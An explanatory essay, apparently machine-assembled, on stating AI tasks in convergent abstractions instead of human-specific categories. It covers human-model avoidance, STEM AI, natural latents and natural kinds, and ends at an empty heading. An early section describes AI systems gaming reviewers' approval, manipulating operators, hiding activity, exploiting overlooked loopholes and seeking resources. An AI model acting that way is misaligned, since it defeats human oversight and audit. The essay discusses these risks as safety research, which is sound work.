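# Stating tasks for AI in convergent abstractions instead of human-specific categories

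## What would it mean to state a task without human-specific categories?

A task specification is a statement of what counts as an AI system doing its task. It can be a sentence, a formula or a scoring program. Many current specifications depend on knowledge about people. For example, a chatbot asked to make a letter friendlier needs some grasp of what readers find friendly. Some AI safety researchers would like at least some very capable systems to work without that knowledge. Developers would train and use such a system, called a domain-restricted system, on a limited subject such as chemistry or circuit design, and would keep data about people out of it.

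Humans write the task specifications, and many of their words, such as "safe", "waste" and "useful", apply to things only depending on what somebody wants. If nobody can state a worthwhile task without such words, the system will need a model of people after all to work out what the words cover. One reply is that other categories, such as solid object or temperature, would appear in any competent account of the physical world, so a task stated only in those categories would bring in nothing specifically human.

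### Why leave people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case for avoiding human models, which are any parts of a system that represent human preferences, approval, behavior or thinking. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. It tracks people's approval, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

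Their first worry comes from that gap. Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They first try it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers can check the designs only with their own judgment. If the system has no model of that judgment, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design, since the system had no way to aim for what looks good to them. If it does have such a model, some of its search may have gone into pleasing reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers then lose an independent audit, and they compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

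Suppose half of all candidate designs are bad, and reviewers pass every good design and one in ten bad ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If knowledge about the reviewers raises the pass rate of bad designs to eight in ten, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

Leaving out human models does not fully solve this problem. Engineers who reject flawed designs and debug the system until something passes are also selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system, and so less often than pressure from the system's own optimization. Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, found the audit argument less persuasive because a design that satisfies the engineers already fits their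 preferences to some degree, so information about those preferences must have entered the design process at some point.

The remaining arguments are mostly about mistakes. The unintended things a faulty system does will depend on what it knows. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy case, the sign of a system's objective is flipped. If the objective was to solve puzzles, the result is a nuisance, but if it was to maximize human welfare, the result is about the worst outcome possible. A system that holds and pursues an accurate account of human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. Manipulation is a more immediate danger, because a good psychological model of operators makes it much easier to hide activity from them or guess which loophole they will overlook. The last two worries are more speculative. Detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering, and they might give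 rise to agent-like subsystems with their own aims.

In a later conversation with Shah, published in 2021, Garrabrant said that the post had omitted his strongest reason. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, overseers might learn to tell from a system's internals whether it was reasoning about physics or about people. He had no such hope for telling legitimate reasoning about people from attempted manipulation, so he wanted to rule out all reasoning about people. On this version of the argument, the wording of a task matters a good deal, because even one word that leads the system to reason about human wants would make it do what he wanted to rule out.

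### STEM AI and the problem of usefulness

In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a concrete version of this idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect the computation inside a trained network, to check that the model was not considering anything outside those subjects. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, has an entry on a similar idea called the "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but models human minds, and possibly its own, only in limited detail.

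Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enough economic and medical benefit to justify building such a system. But he warned that a model that stays within its subjects could still build a second model that does not. He also thought STEM AI could not help align later systems, because its safety comes from never considering humans, including what it would take to align an AI with them. It might well speed up the technology for building more powerful AI without helping people learn how to control it.

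Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that their own proposal makes it harder to give a system useful tasks. A system that learns from human preferences can learn what is worth doing directly from those preferences. A system without them needs a human, or another system that does not model humans, to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks" beforehand. Explicit specifications have a poor record because they usually leave out things that people care about. Even tasks that look independent of people reveal a little information about their origins. If a system proves theorems or assembles materials atom by atom, its owners still have to use that ability to make a better future, and the system will not help them judge what would be better.

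Shah made a stronger version of this argument in terms of information. A system could behave in many ways, and each bit of information about the desired behavior halves the number that remain, so twenty bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. The most useful systems will be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits about what humans want, which requires understanding humans very well. Withholding that information therefore limits how useful a system can be.

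The arithmetic is correct, but the argument conflates information about a desired outcome with information about the people who want it. For example, "a compound that stays solid above 3,000 kelvin" rules out nearly every known substance, and a chemistry system could apply that condition without knowing why anyone wants such a compound. Shah's ceiling does apply to tasks whose desired outcome can't be described without information about people, so how much it matters depends on how many tasks are like that.

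In the conversation, Shah was more accommodating than this objection suggests. He placed systems on a scale of how much they model humans, and claimed that a system's position depends mostly on its task, with physics low and marketing high, whatever method supplies the training feedback. Garrabrant got him to concede an exception: feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on its answers, gives the system a lot of extra information about the humans who provide it. Shah guessed that the increase would be tenfold for a physics system and about 1% for a marketing system, but said he had made up the tenfold figure.

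His other objections concern capability. He accepted that narrow scientific systems, such as DeepMind's protein structure predictor AlphaFold, can succeed without human models. But he thought that learning general scientific reasoning from scratch might require something like rerunning evolution, whereas a system with human models could copy human reasoning. He also expected the safety benefit to fade as systems become more capable. A moderately superhuman system that knows nothing about people probably couldn't deceive them, but a far more capable one with goals may seek resources, start learning about the outside world, and quickly find out about people.

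Garrabrant's case required such systems to be possible, safer, and enough to make a decisive difference. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic on each point. Neither expected the approach to work out, but Shah thought the alternative, human feedback with good oversight, had a fair chance, and Garrabrant did not. Both were offering informed hunches without experimental evidence. Garrabrant asked only that somebody investigate the option, and Shah was happy to see AI steered toward physics and engineering and away from sales.

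### Two kinds of word

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information useful for some predictions and drops the rest. Wentworth describes it as summarizing the information from a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, puts an atomically precise description of an apple at around 10^25 degrees of freedom. For many purposes, such as predicting where a thrown apple will land, a handful of variables like position and momentum are enough.

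A convergent abstraction is one that many different capable modelers of a domain would learn, whatever their design or purposes. The solid object is a plausible example, because treating an apple as one body saves so much effort that almost any predictor of moving things should learn to do it. Arithmetic is another example, though it describes no particular kind of thing. Three and two make five whether one is counting sheep or photons. According to the post, aliens would have both abstractions, but would have concepts of chairs and money only if they studied Earth or learned from human data, which a domain-restricted system lacks. The post uses "convergent" in a weaker sense than this, for agreement that may break down when the learner's architecture or training changes.

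An interest-relative term is one whose correct application depends on what some agent wants, needs or finds useful. For example, a dandelion is a weed in a lawn but a crop in a salad grower's field, and studying the dandelion alone can't determine which it is. "Important side effect" is a less obvious and more dangerous example. The reference entry *value laden* describes an AI that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. One cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, and another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood. Most people would call only the second effect important, but an AI could predict both changes perfectly and have no way to tell which one mattered. *Humean degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the general problem, which is that such a concept depends on a choice of preferences that may be complex and hard to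 convey.

A workable test for whether a term is interest-relative is to hold every physical fact fixed, vary what people want, and see whether the term applies to different things. By this test "poison" is interest-relative, although it sounds like a chemical term. *Value laden* observes that some people would class vodka as a poison and others would not, even if they agree about what vodka does to a liver.

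Everyday words often cover both a convergent abstraction and a human-specific category. In the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes how the old idea that it feels hot today developed into two concepts. One is temperature in physics, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the other is the study of how warmth feels to a human nervous system. Someone who writes "hot" in a task specification may mean the physical quantity or the feeling, and only the physical quantity is a candidate for a vocabulary without human-specific categories.

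One view is that the words used to state tasks nearly always reflect human purposes, even when the speaker doesn't notice. *Value laden* argues that "bad impact" seems simple to people because they have their own values built in, but that describing its boundary in purely factual language would take a long message. The other view is that any capable modeler would learn certain categories. The best-known form of this claim is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

 

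Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, draws the contrast in a way both sides could accept. If the border of a concept depends on general relativity, an AI smart enough to learn general relativity will find a simple definition of the concept, but if the border depends on a value judgment, more intelligence may not help, because someone still has to supply the values. The open question is how much of a worthwhile task can be stated with concepts of the first kind.

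### Words, numbers and the choice of task

A request for a building material might read, "Find a solid that conducts less than 0.02 watts per metre-kelvin at 300 kelvin and withstands a pressure of one megapascal." Human interests shape this request in several places, and in a different way in each.

The request uses words such as "solid", "conducts" and "pressure". If these are convergent, a system with no model of people can work out what they apply to from its knowledge of materials. If the request were for "a good insulator for a comfortable home", the system would have to learn what people call good and comfortable.

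The numbers come from human interests. Three hundred kelvin is roughly the temperature at which people live, and one megapascal is there because somebody wants to put weight on the material. But the system needs only the figures to test a sample, because a person has already decided what matters and expressed it as numbers.

That handover can fail, as with the "adequate" simulation of a human brain discussed in *Value laden*. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, so a simulation can't match the original exactly, and "adequate" has to mean close enough to be about as valuable as the original. No single error tolerance obviously captures that. For instance, the simulation must not become psychotic, and a small average error in its signals wouldn't guarantee this. *Value laden* suggests requiring the simulation to preserve a much broader set of properties, one that includes everything people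 care about and much that they don't. This replaces a value judgment with a longer list of physical properties, but whoever writes the list still has to be confident that it leaves out nothing important.

The choice of this task over others also reflects a human interest, in this case wanting warm houses. Changing the vocabulary can't remove that interest, and a task without it would hardly be worth setting. Avoiding human-specific categories also doesn't make the choice of task wise, since a specification for a nerve agent can be written entirely in terms of chemistry.

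The dispute is first about the words because the system has to apply them itself, to candidates no human has seen, whereas a person can settle the numbers and the choice of task before the system starts work. If applying the words takes knowledge of what people want, the system needs a human model, however carefully its developers filtered the training data.

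## Why would capable modelers arrive at the same abstractions?

A system without data about people can apply the word "solid" correctly only if its own study of matter leads it to the same category people use. Nobody can check this for every system engineers might build, so the case for a shared vocabulary depends on general reasons why different modelers would arrive at the same abstractions. Most of these reasons are informal arguments about simplicity and efficiency, but a theorem also gives exact conditions under which one modeler's concept must be recoverable from another's.

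### Simple ideas and limited resources

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made an early argument for convergence in his 1985 essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had surveyed the simplest Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a short table of rules. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

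Minsky concluded that few simple processes do anything useful, and that anything resembling counting without being counting is much more complicated. Minds with limited time and materials have reason to search simple ideas first. If two minds do this and both find something like arithmetic, they have probably found the same arithmetic. Minsky's survey ranked machines by the length of their rule tables, so writing the rules differently would change the ranking, though counting would probably still come early. A bigger limitation is that the survey covered procedures, and a category like "solid", unlike counting, is useful only in a world with certain kinds of matter.

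Compression arguments cover such categories because how well a description compresses depends on the modeler's data. Storing and processing information takes energy, so any physical system that makes predictions benefits from keeping its descriptions short. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats this as one of the most universal pressures on a learner. A modeler can shorten its descriptions by treating an apple as one body, or by describing the crystal lattice of salt once instead of listing every atom in a thousand grains. A modeler that describes the lattice this way has in effect acquired the concept of a salt crystal.

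A short description still has to keep the information the modeler needs for its predictions. Different modelers often need to predict similar things, because most fine detail has no predictable effect on anything far away. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction. It can ignore how each hair moves, because noise swamps the effects of that movement before they reach the mouse. A robot built to catch the cat could also ignore the hairs.

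Nate Soares's *A rough and incomplete review* (2023) makes this point more sharply. Soares imagines predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a box of gas after a long time. With precise enough knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power, a modeler could simulate every collision. Any modeler with substantially less can only give a probability distribution over velocities, and the average energy per particle determines that distribution. A slightly smarter modeler doesn't find a variable that predicts better than energy, so everyone between a competent physicist and a near-omniscient simulator does best with the same one. Soares calls it a "wild hope" that concepts like trees and windows are at least somewhat like energy in this respect.

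### Natural abstractions and convergent abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis consists of three claims. The first, which he calls abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information that is relevant far away. The second, human compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

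These three claims could fail separately. The world might allow good summaries while different minds pick different ones, or AI systems might agree with each other but not with people. Stating a task in shared terms requires all three claims to hold for the words in that task.

In their 2023 analysis of Wentworth's program, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that it also requires the shared abstractions to be roughly discrete. A rotating gear, for example, has a speed of rotation and a temperature. One modeler might track those two quantities, while another tracks the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. If all such mixtures were equally useful, "temperature" would be one point on a continuum, and the system's closest concept might differ slightly from the one its user meant. Minsky's sparseness argument gives some reason to expect gaps between useful concepts,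 at least among the simplest ones. The hypothesis does not require every modeler to have every abstraction already. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they learn it from a few examples when they see it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a few examples. That is far too little information to pick out one category from all possible ones, so babies must do nearly all of the narrowing before they hear the word. This is strong evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar minds would share them, because babies have the same kind of brain and body as the adults who teach them.

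*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the May 2026 post, accepts that minds converge but makes a weaker claim about why. Its author is probably Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, since an earlier post by Kulveit opens with the same example of sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins. These animals evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water. But the shared shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look very different from sharks.

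The post applies this to learning. Learners will converge when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of workable solutions. As they come to share more of their environment, they should share more concepts:

| What the modelers have in common | Concepts they should share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure, changes of reference frame |
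| Also a similar physical scale and similar surroundings | Solid objects, liquids, containers, paths, agents, tools, obstacles, boundaries, markets |
| Also study of Earth or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

A domain-restricted system should have the concepts in the top row, and it may acquire some of those in the middle row if its data describe matter at roughly human scale. A concept in the middle row can be widely shared and still be interest-relative, so two modelers could share it and disagree about what it applies to. For example, any agent that moves around with a goal may have a concept of an obstacle, but a river is an obstacle to a hiker and a route to a canoeist.

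Even the top row may be less independent of people than it looks. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". A chemistry system trained only on laboratory measurements would still have learned from quantities that chemists chose to measure.

Some readers of the May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned whether its distinction was real. One commented that wings evolved repeatedly because physical law restricts how anything can fly, so convergence and the structure of the world are two aspects of the same phenomenon. Another thought that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. If agreement required learners to share much more than that, this reader said, the hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be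 interesting.

When two learners arrive at the same abstractions, their agreement alone doesn't show which shared condition caused it. Two networks might agree because the world has one good summary, or because their designers built them alike and gave them similar data. The difference matters for task specifications because the second kind of agreement could disappear when developers change the architecture. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a 2026 paper, provides some support for the idea that training pressures cause convergence. In its experiments, training on multiple tasks drove models toward similar representations even when the tasks did not overlap, but some tasks interfered when the models later had to take in new entities.

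### When one modeler's concept must be recoverable from another's

Compression arguments make convergence plausible but don't guarantee it, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized this problem. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one modeler can still be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another's model.

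In a thought experiment, two modelers, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, which is a quantity the modeler does not observe directly. Bob's latent variable may be nothing like Alice's.

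The theorem uses two conditions. A latent variable L satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

For example, early rolls of a loaded die help predict later rolls, but only because they show how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the loading can't predict later rolls any better by seeing the early ones. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate, so each variable fully explains why the two parts of the world are related.

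The other condition is redundancy. A variable R is redundant if it can be worked out from either part of the world alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the color. In practice, redundancy is only approximate. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a quantity that can be worked out with certainty has none.

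The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to pass through the mediator. Either part alone is enough to find R, so both contain the information about R, and the mediator must contain it too.

The exact case has a short proof. When the mediator is fixed at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one of the two parts. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if R doesn't vary. R therefore has a single value for each value of the mediator.

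Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it is both a mediator and redundant. Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's is a mediator. Because Alice's is redundant, any mediator Bob uses determines it, even if he keeps track of many things that she ignores. If both have natural latents over the same two parts of the world, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

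Alice can get this guarantee only if her variable satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which counts as a mediator because someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. For Alice's variable to follow from Bob's in this case, X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, and these two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

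The second half of the theorem limits only what can be guaranteed for every possible Bob, including one who just memorizes half of the data. Two modelers with similar designs and training may still share many concepts that aren't natural latents. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will, which fits the weaker hypothesis of the May 2026 post.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell give a worked example with approximation errors. Carol has a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

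The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches usually have the same majority. A coin with a 60% chance of heads will almost never give a tails majority in 1,000 flips, but a coin with a 51% chance will do so about a quarter of the time.

Averaged over all possible biases, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 (1/√1000). The median is in serious doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. In those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

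In the approximate version of the theorem, someone who knows the mediator has an uncertainty about the redundant variable of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the coin's bias can name the first batch's majority with very little doubt. Wentworth and Lorell add that more careful bookkeeping would lower the bound to 0.058 bits in this case.

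Carol's median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and you couldn't predict that from the median alone. The bias is a better candidate, but a batch of 1,000 flips determines it only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch but leaves some of the relationship between the batches unexplained. Most interesting natural latents are approximate in this way, so their usefulness depends on keeping both errors small.

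### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions for the two parts of the world, though they can disagree about everything else. This is a difficulty for the very capable systems that motivated the proposal, since people would build them partly to predict better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the similar case of a new scientific theory replacing an old one. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory fully explains how they are related, the old theory's natural latents over those parts carry over. Terms from current physics should therefore carry over to a more advanced physics wherever current physics already predicts well. A task-giver would have no such guarantee for materials under conditions that existing theory gets wrong.

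Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized Wentworth's earlier work for depending on this choice. In their example, two particles lie on a line, and their positions are either both positive or both negative. Either particle's position is enough to tell which case holds, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't indicate which side of zero they are on, so the information is no longer redundant.

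Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the universe, because causes act locally. An agent's sensors don't normally combine five distant patches of space in one reading. Changing the description within a patch makes no difference to the theory, so he considered that freedom harmless. The critics were unconvinced, answering that a physicist can reasonably use a center of mass and that many small local changes of description can add up to one that mixes distant places. Wentworth's answer seems adequate for a system that receives readings from sensors at separate locations, but less so for one whose data arrive already processed into quantities that cover a whole sample.

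A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raised the related problem that colors may form a cluster under one measure of similarity but not another. Colors with similar red, green and blue components, for example, may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Another commenter replied that definitions based on information don't use distances. If dots on a rubber sheet come from two sources, stretching the sheet doesn't change that. This reply addresses the choice of scale within X₁ or X₂, but not the choice of X₁ and X₂ themselves, which was the difficulty with the two particles.

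The most demanding assumption is that a natural latent exists. An exact one requires some fact that can be read with certainty from either part of the world and that accounts for everything relating the two parts. Many relationships don't meet this condition. Suppose a rain sensor reads "wet" half the time, and a second sensor agrees with it on nine days out of ten. Every combination of readings sometimes occurs, so no fact about one reading follows with certainty from the other, yet the readings are clearly related. If a modeler uses the first reading as the latent variable, mediation holds exactly, but someone who sees only the second sensor still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first reading, nearly half of the one bit it contains.

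Soares had raised a similar objection with Wentworth about an earlier result, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Roughly, it shows that if a small summary of a large system's data captures everything relevant to some underlying quantity, most of the system follows a convenient kind of probability distribution. Soares wanted to know when such summaries exist and why they are so common, but the theorem assumes that one exists. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

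Soares's other main objection was that Wentworth's theorems applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner used the example of the rotating gear to make the same objection. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but by the time its effects reach another galaxy, noise has destroyed the information, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance may miss the abstractions people use. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later said he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

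The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, since it needs only two observations and explicitly bounds the error. The bound gets worse with more separate observations, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500. The question about windows is still open, because nobody has shown that everyday concepts correspond to natural latents with small errors.

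### From shared information to shared concepts

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem concerns what information a model contains, and that information can be in a form that is useless in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated this with a one-way function, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a message completely determines the message, but nobody can feasibly recover the message from it. Wentworth fully agreed that the theory needed an account of how minds encode abstractions. His theorem with Lorell has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that two agents would still face the difficult task of working out which words refer to which natural latents. If a task is specified using the word "solid", a system's internal state could therefore determine whether a sample is solid without the system having any concept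 it could readily use to apply the word.

The theorem also doesn't show that Bob will use Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that he often will. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains how two parts of the world are related, so a system with limited bandwidth should tend to pass that information along and drop the rest. It is also the most informative variable that can be recovered from either part alone, so a system whose inputs may be missing or faulty should tend to track it. Both reasons plausibly apply to a chemistry system with limited memory and noisy instruments.

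Soares expected less from this kind of argument than Wentworth did. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which ones it focuses on. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly treats natural latents as one important source of convergence that doesn't settle which abstractions a particular learner will use.

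Other theoretical work is aimed at closing this gap. Wentworth has a separate program on "selection theorems", which would show that systems under a given pressure develop a given property. One such theorem might show that many learners come to use natural latents. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the problem of storing information about many variables efficiently, so that a question about a few of them can be answered without searching through everything else.

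In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that a program built around an empirical claim had produced no major experiments after more than three years. Wentworth answered that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right definitions quickly than about producing defensible results. His critics thought that research on the internals of neural networks was already making progress on whether different systems learn the same concepts, and they doubted that the theory had done much to make a decisive test possible.

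## How far do categories depend on the interests and scale of the modeler?

The arguments for convergence depend on the assumption that modelers need to predict roughly similar things. But a chemist and a cook need to predict different things about the same salt, and a very capable AI system might need to predict things that neither has ever cared about. Philosophers have long argued about how much categories depend on their users' interests. They call a grouping a natural kind if it reflects the structure of the world rather than just the classifier's convenience, and they disagree about whether any grouping fully meets that standard.

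### One set of joints or many

Plato compared good classification to butchery that cuts an animal at its joints. Realists about natural kinds think the world has such joints whether or not anyone looks for them. Theodore Sider holds that whether a category matches them does not depend on human language, concepts or biology. David Lewis held that a small number of properties, perhaps including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are more natural the more simply one can define them from these. Realism would help a task-giver only if capable minds also find the joints and use them.

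Pluralists think different purposes justify different groupings. Philip Kitcher holds that there is no higher standard for judging concepts than the purposes of inquiry, which people set. John Dupré sees no reason to expect everyday biological categories to converge on scientific ones. Even within biology, ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, points out that a butcher has only one project, while scientists have many. They can study a pig through its molecules, cells or metabolism, and none of these is the uniquely natural way to divide it. Magnus still counts himself a modest realist because he thinks all these divisions are real, even though there are too many to use them all.

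In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall takes up Robin Hendry's suggestion that even the chemical elements, which look like the safest case for realism, could have been classified differently. Chemists define an element by its atomic number. If early chemists had cared more about how fast reactions go, they might have used atomic weight as well. Scientists who cared only about what materials do in a centrifuge might have sorted everything by density, which cuts across the elements.

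Franklin-Hall builds an argument against realism from such cases. Realists usually identify natural kinds by looking at the categories of mature sciences, but those categories partly reflect what scientists wanted to explain. If the real kinds don't depend on people, it is remarkable luck that human interests led to them. A realist could answer that success in prediction steers scientists toward the right interests. Franklin-Hall replies with two imaginary scientists. One wants to explain every detail of every individual, and so puts each individual in its own kind. The other cares only about the coarsest patterns and uses much broader categories than ours. Both succeed by their own standards, so success gives neither a reason to change.

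Realists can more easily explain progress in classification, since the periodic table looks like a discovery rather than a change of taste. Franklin-Hall thinks her view can explain it too. Doctors once believed that childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath in women, and they grouped these symptoms as hysteria. They dropped the category after learning that the symptoms didn't go together as they had thought, which counts as progress on any view.

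### Categories that serve many inquirers

The simplest interest-based theory is that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. Franklin-Hall asks us to imagine that humanity's only aim was to pick out a group of three ceiling fans and one particular geranium. On this theory, the universe would then contain two natural kinds, those four things and everything else. Even people who think interests matter will find this hard to accept.

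A better theory counts only the aims of describing, predicting and explaining. Inquirers with different aims of this sort often end up with the same categories, and Franklin-Hall gives two reasons why.

Modelers with different interests can arrive at the same categories, partly because properties come in clusters. Samples of copper, for example, share a color, a melting point and a high conductivity. Someone who sorts metals by melting point and someone who sorts them by conductivity will both put the copper in one pile.

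The other reason is that some parts have many uses. Neurons in a snail and in a seal differ in many ways, but all of them tend to release neurotransmitters when certain neurotransmitters reach them. This tendency helps to explain a wide range of animals' abilities, so scientists who set out to explain quite different behaviors will still need the category "neuron".

Neither reason guarantees agreement. Some features of the immune system vary so much within a species that an animal may have more in common with members of another species than with its own. Tooth wear can depend on local conditions, so animals of different species living in the same place may match each other better than they match distant relatives. Biologists who cared only about the effects of these features would group animals differently than our biologists do, without being wrong.

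Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most "neighboring agents", whose aims and capacities differ somewhat from ours. A category doesn't have to be the best one for each of them. An inquirer who shares all our interests except an interest in wombats is a near neighbor, and one who cares only about the relative speeds of animals is much further away. The ceiling fans and the geranium fail the test because hardly any neighbor would have a use for them. Constellations also fail, because sailors could have divided the sky in other ways and navigated just as well.

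On this account, convergence comes in degrees and is always relative to a range of agents. Widening the range tends to leave fewer categories that serve nearly everyone in it. Whether "solid" is a convergent abstraction therefore depends on which modelers are supposed to converge on it.

### Jaguars, bats and small brown mushrooms

Ethnobiologists, who study how different societies classify living things, have measured how closely the categories of people with different aims agree. Ludwig's *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* brings their results into the philosophical debate. Jared Diamond found that 85% of 110 bird categories used by the Fore of Papua New Guinea matched scientific ones exactly. For the Tzeltal Maya of Chiapas in Mexico, 61% of basic plant categories matched a scientific species. The figure for Tzeltal animal categories ranged from 44% to 92%, depending on the method, and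 was highest for vertebrates.

Shared interests can't fully explain such high rates. Ludwig imagines someone who classifies animals only by how likely they are to attack and how to behave when meeting one. A zoologist shares none of these criteria and uses anatomy, genes and descent instead, yet both would pick out jaguars, because the properties of jaguars occur together. Ludwig borrows the philosopher Matthew Slater's comparison with a clique of friends. If you see a few of them at the mall, you can expect the rest to be there too.

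The disagreements have several causes, which Ludwig illustrates with categories from different peoples:

| Category | What it covers | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar (Itza' Maya and zoologists) | One species | Serves both groups |
| *Sunai pul* (Irula, southern India) | A grass that botanists had not recognized as distinct | DNA tests confirmed it as a separate species |
| *Ch'iich'* (Itza' Maya) | Birds and bats | The shared properties are real, but zoologists don't classify by them |
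| *Tsa' wakax* (Tzeltal Maya) | Small, brownish, inedible grassland mushrooms found from June to October | The properties probably don't stay together outside the region |
| *Bol lu'* (Tzeltal Maya) | Inedible, poisonous or unknown mushrooms | The members share little beyond being useless to the Tzeltal |

The Itza' group bats with birds. The two usually share wings, light bones, a high metabolism, similar enemies and a diet of fruit or insects, and both spread seeds. Because the Itza' pay close attention to ecological roles, this grouping helps them make many good predictions. Zoologists could accept all these facts and still classify by descent. So even when properties cluster in the world, modelers converge on a category only if they find the same cluster useful.

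Interests can affect what belongs to a category, or only why people have the category. If the Tzeltal found a use for one of the *bol lu'* mushrooms, it would presumably leave the category, even though the mushroom itself hadn't changed. This makes *bol lu'* interest-relative in the sense used earlier. Interests may also explain why the Tzeltal have the category *tsa' wakax*, but anyone with a list of its physical features could apply it. Franklin-Hall gives a similar example, animals that have cloven hooves and chew their cud, a class that matters in Jewish dietary law. A system with concepts of hooves and chewing could pick out these animals without knowing anything about religion. So a task specification can use a category that isn't convergent, as long as convergent terms are enough to define it.

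The match rates, like babies' quick word learning, are weaker evidence about AI because all the classifiers were human. Some researchers attribute part of the agreement to evolved human cognition. The jaguar argument depends less on human cognition, since it concerns how properties occur together, but it still requires both classifiers to notice individual animals and treat them as the things to sort.

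### Is an AI system a near enough neighbor?

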